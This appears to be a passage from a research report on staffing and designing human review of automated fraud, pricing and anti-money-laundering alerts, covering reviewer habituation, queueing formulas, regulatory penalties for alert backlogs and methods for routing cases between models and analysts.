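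The work in these studies is closer to fraud review and pricing than a nurse's telephone call is, but comparisons by time of day or number of decisions can mislead. Loan applications reviewed at midday may differ from those reviewed at nine, and an analyst may issue many forecasts on a day when the news is hard to interpret. The Swedish study handles this problem better than the others, so I would give it more weight. A firm has little reason to assume that analysts judge worse in the seventh hour of an ordinary shift, so software that sends them easier cases late in the day may be unnecessary.

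### Do reviewers get used to approving?

A reviewer who checks closely at first and finds little wrong gradually checks less. This habituation develops over weeks or months, so a night's sleep would not remove it. The best recent evidence comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents. An agent proposes a change to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a person approves it, asks for changes or just comments.

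In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals. Together they made 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and compared the tenths across the whole group.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
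| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many as before.

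The median time between an agent's proposal and the review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This figure includes the time a proposal spent waiting, so the increase doesn't mean people read more carefully. Yu and colleagues suspect a growing backlog.

To test whether everyone had become more relaxed about AI code during 2025, Yu and colleagues estimated how much each reviewer's approvals depended on the number of earlier reviews and how much on the date. Experience made approval more likely for 65% of reviewers, while the date had little effect on average. However, experience and the date always increase together, so this method can separate them only when people review at an uneven pace.

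A comparison with code written by people is more convincing. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' work and 37.8% of people's work in the same projects. By June, approval of people's work had fallen to 29.1%, and approval of the agents' work was about ten points higher, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

The agents' proposals did not get shorter, which is some evidence that reviewing them did not get easier. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, since a short proposal can contain a serious fault that is hard to spot.

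Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't show whether reviewers missed more errors. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments points to habituation, because reviewers with justified trust would have kept inspecting as closely. I find this less persuasive than they do, since better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The rise in approvals was also clear only for reviewers of GitHub Copilot, the agent with the most data. For the other three, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change.

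In a fraud queue, the habit could depend on whether most alerts are false or real. Analysts at the 2019 merchant would probably get used to clearing alerts because most were false, while analysts at OCBC would probably get used to confirming them because most were real. A payments firm could run a stronger test than Yu and colleagues did, because cardholders' disputes eventually reveal many of the fraudulent payments that analysts approved. If approvals and missed frauds both rose as analysts gained experience, habituation would be a much more likely explanation than justified trust.

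Reviewers can also keep trusting a model after it has become less accurate. Fraudsters change their methods, so a model that was accurate in spring may be poor by autumn. Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* includes an April 2026 survey of 230 people, 37% of whom chose fraud detection as the type of detection AI with the highest risk of such drift, false positives or governance problems.

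### How often do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias can affect a reviewer who has just started a shift and is new to the system. The reviewer sees the recommendation before forming a judgment, and agreeing with it takes less effort than assessing the case from scratch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before reaching their own.

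BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians checked knee scans for torn ligaments. With an AI system's help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, fewer than two scans in every 100, to automation bias. The system therefore prevented many more mistakes than it caused. But these figures don't show how accurate the system would have been alone, which a firm paying for human review also needs to know.

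Reminding people of their responsibility may not help. BrainFacts also reports that people using an AI tool to choose job candidates were no less biased when researchers stressed to them that the final decision was their own.

Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are concerned about "automation complacency", in which bored workers overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right. These concerns don't show how often bank staff miss such mistakes. The closest measurement in fraud is mildly reassuring, since the 2019 merchant's analysts caught about the same share of fraud whether or not they saw the model's score. Misleading scores could still have changed analysts' minds in some cases.

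### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Breaks are the traditional remedy for lost vigilance. NHS guidance calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening, and EU rules require one every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. Laboratory studies mostly support breaks, but the field evidence is weaker. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study in which some screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time and others could choose to stop at any point up to 60 minutes. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats.

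Breaks can also make reviewers perform worse at first. The English mammogram experts were slower and raised more false alarms just after a break, so each interruption undid part of the improvement. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of more than 170,000 cases, also found a higher recall rate in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues now recommend letting experts choose when to stop. That seems a sensible policy for fraud teams too, as long as the queue leaves analysts free to do so. Staff also need rest whether or not it makes them more accurate.

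Rotation, which moves people between tasks or queues, is mainly a remedy for habituation. Yu and colleagues suggest it to stop any one person from reviewing too much of an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to protect attention, and Crosman's report includes similar advice for banks. None of them tested it. Rotation could also make reviews worse if reviewers need time to settle into each new type of case, as the mammogram experts seemed to after a break. A firm could test rotation cheaply by rotating half of its team for a few months and comparing the frauds each half missed.

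Mixing different types of case is meant to relieve monotony. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on mistakes the system was likely to make. The workshops are good evidence of what reviewers find tolerable, but they did not test whether more varied work made reviewers more accurate.

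Raising the share of true cases can reduce misses of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce these misses. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

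Later attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers detected no more real cancers when test images with known cancers were inserted than when two people read each case. A more recent paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describes the effect as "particularly stubborn". *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports some success, but an employer could not realistically keep giving its staff false feedback.

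In fraud review, a burst of practice cases may be worthwhile even if it leads to more false alarms. Under the cost assumptions for the 2019 merchant, and for payments of equal size, the merchant would gain as long as the practice led to fewer than four wrongful refusals for each extra fraud caught. Seeded cases could provide this practice if reviewers learned the answers soon afterwards.

Giving reviewers fewer cases can reduce overload, but too little work can also harm attention. If a system rarely needs correction, its overseers get little practice and may lose track of what it is doing. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. An analyst who sees three alerts an hour, nearly all of them routine, might be less prepared for an unusual one than a colleague who sees 20. The baggage study found that attention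 suffered at high workloads and held up fairly well at lower ones, so overload is probably the more immediate danger for most fraud teams. No study here identifies the caseload below which a fraud analyst becomes less alert.

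## How many cases can a team of reviewers handle?

A firm can calculate how many reviewers it needs to keep up with the queue, but it cannot look up the caseload at which their judgment starts to suffer. The calculation uses the number of alerts that arrive per hour, the number of reviewers on duty, and the average handling time, which is the time a reviewer spends on one case, excluding the wait before it.

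Suppose 60 alerts arrive per hour and each takes six minutes to review. Each hour then brings six hours of work. Eight reviewers have eight hours available in that time, so their utilisation, the share of available time that cases take up, is 75%.

Six reviewers would have a utilisation of 100%, and their backlog would tend to grow for as long as the firm ran the queue this way. Alerts don't arrive at exactly one per minute. In a quiet spell some reviewers have nothing to do, and they can't save that time for later. In a busy spell a queue forms, and the team has no spare capacity to clear it.

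### How long do alerts wait?

In 1917 the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published formulas for how long telephone callers wait for a free line. Call centres still use one of them, Erlang C, to decide how many staff they need. It gives the chance that a new case has to wait because everyone is busy.

Let *a* be the hours of work that arrive per hour (six in this example) and *c* the number of reviewers. The chance of waiting is

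C = X ÷ (S + X)

where

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 3! is 1 × 2 × 3. S represents the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and X those in which none is. With seven reviewers, S is 244.6 and X is 388.8, so C is 0.61, which means about 61% of alerts have to wait.

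Two more formulas turn that chance into waiting times. Here *h* is the handling time and *t* is any length of wait, both in minutes:

Mean wait = C × h ÷ (c − a)

Share of cases waiting longer than t = C × e^(−(c − a) × t ÷ h)

For seven reviewers, the mean wait is 0.61 × 6 ÷ 1, or about 3.7 minutes. The table compares this with the mean wait for other teams and after a 15% rise in alerts.

| Alerts per hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Mean wait | Cases waiting over 15 minutes |
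|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 100% | No stable average | No stable share |
| 60 | 7 | 86% | 3.7 minutes | 5% |
| 60 | 8 | 75% | 1.1 minutes | 0.2% |
| 69 | 7 | 99% | 57 minutes | 75% |
| 69 | 8 | 86% | 3.3 minutes | 4% |

These waits end when a reviewer opens the case. Firms often set a service level for the decision instead, such as "95% of cases decided within 15 minutes", which is much harder to meet. Under the same assumptions, seven reviewers would decide only about 79% of alerts in that time, and adding more could not raise that share above 92%, because 8% of reviews would take more than 15 minutes. To reach 95%, the firm would need shorter reviews or a longer deadline.

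### Why does delay grow so sharply near full use?

Seven reviewers can handle 70 alerts an hour. When 60 arrive each hour, they have room for ten more, so they can clear a backlog of 20 in about two hours. When 69 arrive, they have room for only one more, so the same backlog takes about 20 hours to clear, and new bursts of alerts will almost certainly arrive before then.

The rise in alerts cuts c − a in the formula for the mean wait from 1 to 0.1, which alone makes the mean wait ten times as long. It also raises the chance of having to wait from 61% to 96%. Together, these changes increase the mean wait from 3.7 minutes to 57 minutes.

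The 57 minutes is a steady-state average, which the queue would reach only after more than a week of round-the-clock operation at 69 alerts an hour. One busy afternoon would therefore cause much less delay. But a permanent rise of 15% would be a serious problem, and a manager might not notice how serious for several days.

Longer reviews have a similar effect. Reviews at the 2019 merchant took almost a third longer when the screen also listed the inputs behind the score. If the six-minute reviews in this example grew by the same proportion, each hour would bring 7.9 hours of work, and a team of seven would keep falling further behind.

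Large teams can safely work closer to full capacity than small ones. If 600 alerts arrived per hour and the firm had 70 reviewers, utilisation would still be 86%, but the mean wait would be only about five seconds, because with so many reviewers somebody is nearly always about to finish. For the same reason, dividing a team makes waits longer. If the firm split its eight reviewers into two groups of four, each with its own queue and half of the alerts, the mean wait would rise from 1.1 minutes to 3.1. Specialist queues may still be worthwhile if specialists are faster or more accurate, but a firm should take the extra delay into account.

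### Where does the formula go wrong?

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. In the model, all reviewers are equally fast and take cases in order of arrival, and every alert stays in the queue until somebody opens it.

Fraud queues don't meet most of these assumptions. A criminal who tests a batch of stolen cards can set off hundreds of alerts within minutes, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Volumes also change during the day, so a firm should repeat the calculation for each part of the day. But waits are shorter if review times vary less from case to case. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean wait would be roughly half as long.

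A short queue can also be misleading. An alert that reaches its deadline leaves the queue without a reviewer's decision, which shortens the wait for the others. Reviewers may also hurry when they see a long queue. In both cases, the measured waits would be shorter than the formula predicts, but the decisions would be worse.

The arithmetic is simpler for weekly price reviews and long investigations. A case can usually wait a few hours without harm, so the main question is whether the total hours of work fit into the week. If Zalando's managers proposed overrides for 7% of its 600,000 products and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the work would take 700 hours, or a full week for 20 people. That may help explain why the company's pricing managers approve proposals in batches.

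### How long does a review take?

The staffing calculation is only as accurate as the handling time it uses, and few handling times have been published. The most quoted figure for money-laundering work comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects suspicious activity reports. It is often described as 25 to 315 minutes for the final stages of a report.

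FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) divides the work into six stages. A bank runs a monitoring system, reviews the alerts, gathers information to turn the credible ones into cases, decides whether each case merits a report, documents any decision not to report, and prepares and files the reports. The 25 to 315 minutes covers only the filing stage. FinCEN allowed 20 minutes to write and submit a follow-up report on activity the bank had already reported, plus five to store it. It allowed 300 minutes to write and submit a complex new report that staff enter by hand, plus 15 to store it.

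FinCEN separately counted 20 minutes for deciding whether a new case merits a report and 25 minutes for documenting a decision not to file one. More than half of the 20 minutes is supervisors' time, so it doesn't measure how long an investigator takes. FinCEN gave no estimate for the first three stages, which include the review of alerts, because it lacked the data. The 25 to 315 minutes therefore don't cover alert review, and a bank can't use them to work out how many people its alert queue needs.

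Banks think the official estimate is far too low. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, in which banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each report they filed, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. FinCEN's total of 5.46 million hours for the 2.75 million reports filed in 2019, which works out to 1.98 hours each, excludes alert reviews and investigations. The banks' average may include them. The institute also has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome.

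Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) say in *Co-Investigator AI*, without giving data, that investigators often need several hours to write the account in one report. The table lists these figures alongside those from earlier sections.

| Task | Time per case | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Card-payment alert at the 2019 merchant | 51 to 67 seconds | Measured in an experiment |
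| Escalated alert at the same merchant | 10 minutes | Researchers' allowance |
| Alert in a simulation of Brazil's instant payments | 6 minutes (median) | Assumption |
| Money-mule alert at OCBC | More than an hour | Calculated from staff numbers and weekly alerts |
| Deciding whether a case merits a report | 20 minutes | FinCEN's estimate |
| Documenting a decision not to report | 25 minutes | FinCEN's estimate |
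| Writing, filing and storing a report | 25 to 315 minutes | FinCEN's estimate |
| All work per report filed | 21.41 hours | Survey by an industry group |

Only the first of these directly measures people reviewing alerts. There seems to be no sound public figure for how long it takes to review a typical bank fraud alert or to review one price carefully, or for how many cases a reviewer can judge well in a day, so firms have to measure these themselves.

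A staffing plan should use times from reviewers who are under no pressure and whose decisions somebody has checked. If the times come from a team that is already rushing, they will be short, and the plan will keep the team rushing. The plan should use the mean time per case, because a few long cases can take up much of the day. The English mammogram experts' mean time was nearly twice their median, so a service staffed on the median would have had about half the time it needed.

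### How should a firm set a workload limit?

A reviewer can spend only part of an eight-hour shift on the queue. If breaks take 60 minutes, training and meetings 30, second reviews of colleagues' cases 45, and write-ups not included in the handling time another 45, five hours remain. If the firm also wants the seven-person team's 86% utilisation, the reviewer has about 257 minutes for casework. At six minutes each, that is about 43 cases, compared with 80 if the whole shift were available.

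The same allowances affect hiring. Keeping seven people at the queue for eight hours takes 56 hours of queue time, and each person supplies five. The firm needs 12 people on the shift, plus more to cover holidays and sickness.

A limit of 43 cases works only if the cases take about as long as each other. Suppose a routine alert takes four minutes and a suspected scam takes 20, because the reviewer has to ring the customer. A reviewer with 40 routine alerts has 160 minutes of work. A reviewer with 30 routine alerts and ten suspected scams has the same number of cases but 320 minutes of work, which is more than the day allows. If the firm weights each type of case by how long it usually takes to handle carefully, it can share out work fairly and see when somebody has too much.

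A firm should therefore set the main limit in hours of careful work, which protects a reviewer who gets a run of difficult cases. It should also count cases, to catch reviewers who are going too fast. If a reviewer closes 90 cases in 257 minutes when each should take six minutes, they have spent less than three minutes on each, and a manager should find out why before treating the speed as good performance.

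A quota that ignores difficulty, such as 60 cases a day, rewards the quickest answer. In many queues that means approving the payment or agreeing with the system, since neither needs a phone call or much explanation. At the 2019 merchant, escalating one case took about as long as reviewing 12 ordinary alerts, so an analyst with a quota would have had a good reason to avoid escalation, even though it was the most reliable choice.

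FinCEN's estimates suggest that anti-money-laundering teams face a similar incentive. Reviewing a case and documenting a decision not to report it takes 45 minutes. Reviewing and reporting a fairly simple case takes a bank between 65 and 95 minutes, and a complex one can take more than five hours. An investigator with a daily target can therefore reach it much sooner by closing cases without reporting them. Nobody seems to have tested how much quotas affect fraud or anti-money-laundering reviewers, but a firm has little to gain from creating the incentive.

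### What went wrong at U.S. Bank?

A firm can also reduce the workload by generating fewer alerts. U.S. Bank did this for years, and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes the consequences in detail.

From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. The software ran 22 queries, or rules for spotting suspicious transactions, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. An employee noted that the number of alerts reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". The bank had between 25 and 30 investigators for much of this period, including 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

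The bank had good evidence that it was missing suspicious activity because of the caps. From 2007 it ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of transactions that fell just below the cut-off. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in the past year's tests had led to a suspicious activity report. For comparison, FinCEN later used a figure of 42% for the share of full cases that end in a report at a group of 13 banks, and those cases had already passed an initial review. If the cut-off had been well placed, a much smaller share of the transactions below it should have led to reports.

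Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off, but the bank instead ended the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended them because they kept revealing a problem it was not fixing. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme had warned in December 2009 that staff were already "stretched dangerously thin". The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had also warned several times against fitting the monitoring to the size of the team.

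Another rule made things worse by stopping the queries from producing a new alert on an account that had already produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A 2013 review of just three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that were worth investigating.

The bank later re-examined several six-month periods for these and its other monitoring failures, which led to 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of those reports to the suppressed alerts. It set a penalty of $185 million. The bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million in a related criminal case, and part of that counted towards the penalty.

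### Limiting the load without limiting the search

A firm can keep its review queue manageable by limiting each person's load or by limiting what it looks for. Suppose a team can review 480 alerts a day and the monitoring system produces 600. If the firm limits the load, a visible backlog grows by 120 alerts a day, and managers must hire people, improve the system or defend the delay. If the firm instead raises the alert threshold until the system produces only 480, there is no backlog, but the suspicious activity behind the other 120 alerts still happens.

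Banks can fairly reply that every monitoring system needs a cut-off and that nobody can investigate everything. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) treat investigators' capacity as the most important constraint and argue that a bank cannot operate a system that raises more alerts than its staff can review. The FFIEC warns against tailoring alert volumes "solely" to existing staff, which presumably still allows banks to consider staffing along with other factors.

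But Nahimana and Gaba's own results show that a model with a low alert volume can be missing most of the laundering. On simulated data, they tuned one model so that about 90% of its alerts would be real. In a test period of 1.43 million transactions, it raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were laundering. About one transaction in 1,000 in the whole dataset was laundering, so the test period would have contained roughly 1,400 laundering transactions, and the model found fewer than 5% of them. An investigator who saw only the alerts would overrate the model, because most of them were correct.

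It is safer to choose the cut-off by checking the cases below it, and then work out how many reviewers the resulting alerts require. The sample checked need not be large. In about 2014, a consultant sampled 68 U.S. Bank accounts that had fallen below the alert limits and found that 26 of them (38%) were, or might be, worth investigating. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 27% and 50%, which is precise enough to show that the limits were wrong.

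A US examiner might well object to OCBC's threshold, which the bank also set to fit its analysts' capacity. But OCBC at least has an estimate of how many money mules it misses, which it could use to decide whether another analyst is worth the cost.

### Have regulators acted on backlogs since?

US regulators have continued to act against banks that have too few staff to review their alerts. In a case against the bank Shinhan, they found that chronic understaffing had contributed to a sizable backlog of alerts and to late reports, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*.

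The largest recent case concerns Bank of America. In a December 2024 order, the OCC (2024) found that the bank lacked appropriate thresholds for deciding when alerts should lead to an investigation and devoted too few resources to investigations. In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against the bank, which admitted the violations set out in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that the bank left suspicious transactions uninvestigated for long periods and reported more than $5 billion of them late. The penalties also covered other failures, including apparent sanctions violations and poor checks on foreign banks' accounts, so it is not known how much of the total was for the delays.

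Software can now also shrink a queue by closing alerts automatically. Willkie (2026) reports that in May 2026 the OCC issued an order against a bank whose software "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that needed further review. The OCC also criticised the bank's staffing. American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* covers what appears to be the same order and names the bank as Community Federal Savings Bank. The bank must hire a consultant to review the transactions its system closed and recommend any reports it should have filed.

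Closing alerts automatically can be sensible, since many queues contain mostly false alerts and people have limited time. But a bank that never samples the closed alerts cannot know how much suspicious activity its analysts never see, though their workload may be reasonable. U.S. Bank was in much the same position after April 2012.

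## Which cases should be sent to a person?

A firm can sensibly close an alert without review if the review would cost more than it is likely to save. The firm can estimate both amounts for each case from a few figures, although some are hard to measure.

### What is one review worth?

Suppose a £2,000 payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, and the firm will approve it unless someone reviews it. Reviewers stop 60% of such frauds but also refuse 3% of good payments, and each wrongful refusal costs the firm £15. Each review costs £4 in labour.

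Net gain = (p × s × L) − ((1 − p) × w × r) − k

*p* is the chance of fraud, *s* the share of frauds that reviewers stop, *L* the loss from a fraud, *w* the share of good payments that reviewers refuse, *r* the cost of each wrongful refusal and *k* the labour cost of a review. In this case the net gain is £24 − £0.44 − £4, or about £19.60. The review would break even at a fraud chance of only 0.37%.

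That calculation compares review with automatic approval, but the firm could also refuse the payment automatically. Refusal would cost £14.70 on average (98% of £15), while review would cost £20.44 in missed frauds, wrongful refusals and labour. If turning away a good customer really costs only £15, the firm should refuse the payment without a review. Review is the cheapest of the three options only when a wrongful refusal costs between about £21 and £680. Above that range, automatic approval is cheapest.

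The calculation also ignores the delay to other cases in the queue. The previous section's team of seven spends six minutes on each alert and receives 60 an hour. According to the Erlang C formula, one more alert per hour would raise the mean wait from 3.68 minutes to 4.32, adding about 38 minutes of waiting across the other 60 alerts. The table assumes that each minute of waiting costs the firm 20p, for example because some customers give up and shop elsewhere.

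| Alerts already arriving per hour | Extra waiting caused by one more | Cost of that waiting | Net gain from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 38 minutes | £7.70 | £11.90 |
| 63 | 88 minutes | £17.70 | £1.90 |
| 64 | 126 minutes | £25.30 | −£5.70 |
| 66 | 328 minutes | £65.60 | −£46.10 |

The review stops being worthwhile at about 64 alerts an hour, although the team can handle 70. These are long-run averages, so a busy half-hour would do less harm than a sustained overload. When the team is overloaded, the firm should drop its least valuable reviews first, and this one may not be among them.

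### A fixed score band

The simplest rule is a fixed review band, like the 2019 merchant's, which uses only one of these figures, the chance of fraud. It is easy to explain and audit, and it treats customers with the same score the same way. But it doesn't account for the amount at stake. On the example's other figures, reviewing a £20 payment with a 10% chance of fraud would lose the firm about £3, while reviewing a £5,000 payment with a 1% chance would gain it more than £25. A band based on the score could easily include the first payment and leave out the second.

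A fixed band also sends more cases to people whenever more payments score inside it, even if no one is free to review them. How much this matters depends on staffing. In *PixSim*, a fixed rule lost its advantage over a queue-aware one when the simulated team was halved.

### Ranking by expected loss

A firm can multiply the amount of each payment by the chance of fraud and review the largest expected losses first. The table compares three payments, again assuming that the firm would otherwise approve them. The third is a suspected scam, which takes longer to review.

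| Payment | Chance of fraud | Expected loss | Review time | Net gain | Net gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 40% | £20 | 6 minutes | £7.70 | £1.29 |
| £2,000 | 2% | £40 | 6 minutes | £19.60 | £3.26 |
| £5,000 | 2% | £100 | 20 minutes | £46.20 | £2.31 |

When reviewers' time is scarce, the firm should rank cases by net gain per minute. In an hour, a reviewer could check ten payments like the second, for a gain of £196, or three like the third, for £139. Ranking by score would instead put the £50 payment first, and ranking by expected loss would put the £5,000 payment first.

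The error rate among automated decisions can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by number or by value. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) found that the rate was about three times as high by value as by number in a set of European card payments, but far lower by value than by number in a set of Bitcoin transactions.

Ranking by value needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ordering. If the model estimates a 2% chance of fraud and the true figure is 0.3%, the firm will lose money by reviewing the £2,000 payment. Criminals may also learn to keep payments small to avoid review. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes that an AI agent investigate difficult cases after the initial scoring, before a routing policy decides which of them need a person. That could save reviewers' time if the agent's findings are reliable.

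### Learning to defer

The calculation so far uses one figure for how much fraud the reviewers stop, but people are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer means training a system to choose which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person.

Methods for choosing which cases to send to a person grew out of a simpler idea, which Leitão and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, that a model should decline to answer when it is unsure. In 2018 Madras and colleagues pointed out that the person might be just as unsure. Suppose that on one kind of case a model is right 55% of the time and a reviewer 50%, while on another kind the model is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 95%. A system that passes on the model's least certain cases will send the reviewer the first kind, which lowers accuracy. It should send the second kind instead, because the reviewer is right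 more often than the model on those cases.

In their method, each past case adds a penalty to a total that training tries to minimise:

Penalty = (1 − d) × M + d × (H + γ)

If the system decides the case itself, *d* is 0 and the penalty is *M*, which measures the model's error. If it sends the case to a person, *d* is 1 and the penalty is *H*, which is 1 for a human mistake and 0 otherwise, plus a fixed amount γ for using a person.

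Leitão and colleagues give three reasons why the original method is hard to use in fraud review. It needs a human decision on every training case, but analysts at an online shop may see only 5% of purchases. It also trains the model and the routing together, so the model can become useless on the cases it usually passes on, and nobody can decide those cases well if the analysts are away. Finally, it picks the best decision-maker for each case separately, so it could send every case to the best analyst.

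### Sharing cases among analysts with DeCCaF

DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework", tries to fix these problems. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed it largely at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. One model estimates the chance that an alert is fraud. A second estimates the chance that a particular analyst will judge it correctly, and can learn this from records in which only one analyst saw each alert. A third program then shares out a whole batch of alerts, such as a day's work:

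Maximise the sum of Pᵢⱼ × Aᵢⱼ over all alerts and decision-makers, subject to:

- for each alert *i*, the Aᵢⱼ add up to 1
- for each analyst *j*, the Aᵢⱼ add up to Hⱼ

Pᵢⱼ is the estimated chance that decision-maker *j* decides alert *i* correctly, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* receives that alert and 0 if not. The decision-makers include the analysts, automatic approval and automatic refusal. The first constraint assigns each alert to exactly one decision-maker. The second assigns exactly Hⱼ alerts to each analyst, though a firm can make Hⱼ a maximum instead. Costs are included earlier, when the first two models are trained to give more weight to expensive mistakes.

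The program can make better assignments by considering the whole batch at once. Suppose Ana would be right 95% of the time on alert 1 and 90% on alert 2, while Ben would be right 90% and 60% of the time, and each has room for one alert. If the program assigns alert 1 first and gives it to Ana, Ben gets alert 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving alert 1 to Ben and alert 2 to Ana raises it to 1.80.

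Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications to open bank accounts, using a public dataset of artificial records generated from real ones. Nine simulated analysts and the model shared the alerts about equally. A formula set each analyst's chance of error from the details of the application and the alert model's score.

The six scenarios combined two alert volumes with three cost ratios, and each had 25 variations. The table gives the results for the middle cost ratio, where a wrongful refusal costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud. Costs are per 100 alerts, and a missed fraud counts as 1.

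| Who decides the alerts | Cost with fewer alerts | Cost with more alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: all refused | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and model, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and model, shared by an earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and model, shared by DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%, which is roughly its lead over the earlier method across the six scenarios. It significantly outperformed that method in five. In the sixth, which had fewer alerts and the lowest cost for wrongful refusals, it did no better than random assignment.

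These results are only weak evidence of what would work in a real fraud team, because simulated analysts who follow a fixed formula are easier to predict than people who learn, get bored or ask a colleague. The tests also use only analysts designed to do better, on average, than refusing every alert. They can therefore compare ways of sharing out the work once a firm has decided to use people, but they can't show whether human review is worth having.

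An earlier test by much the same team, *FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023), was less encouraging. It used 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios. The simplest method ranked applications by fraud score, refused the top 5%, assigned the next ones to analysts at random until the analysts reached capacity, and accepted the rest. With the full mix of analysts, this method had a loss of about 755, beating both methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes (about 780) and the model alone (918).

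One of the predictive methods did perform best when all the analysts were of certain simpler types, such as those who relied heavily on the model's score. Alves and colleagues suspect the methods had too few examples of caught and missed fraud to learn from. In the later DeCCaF tests, each analyst had about 2,900 past decisions. A firm with less data than that, or with high staff turnover, would probably do better to rank cases by value and assign them at random.

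### Should the threshold depend on the backlog?

DeCCaF treats capacity as a fixed number of cases per batch. In a live queue, the cost of adding a case changes from minute to minute, as the earlier example suggests. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, build this into a mathematical model in which the system either decides a case itself or escalates it to a team of reviewers. The best policy is to escalate whenever

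expected cost of automating ≥ labour cost + cost of making the queue one case longer

The last term, which they call the shadow price of capacity, covers all the future delay that the extra case causes. When the queue is long, an extra case makes more cases wait, so the shadow price is higher and the risk threshold for escalation should rise. As a rough estimate from the delay costs in the first table, the threshold for a £2,000 payment and a reviewer who never makes mistakes would be a 0.6% chance of fraud when 60 alerts arrive per hour, and 3.5% when 66 do.

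The threshold for review should usually fall when the model becomes unreliable, for example because criminals have changed their methods. If fraud becomes twice as common at every score, the expected loss from automating a case doubles, and some cases that were safe to automate now deserve a review. But more cases will need review for as long as the problem lasts, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and is a reason to send them fewer cases. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls only if the added risk outweighs the added congestion. They expect this where mistakes do far more harm than delay, as they often do in fraud.

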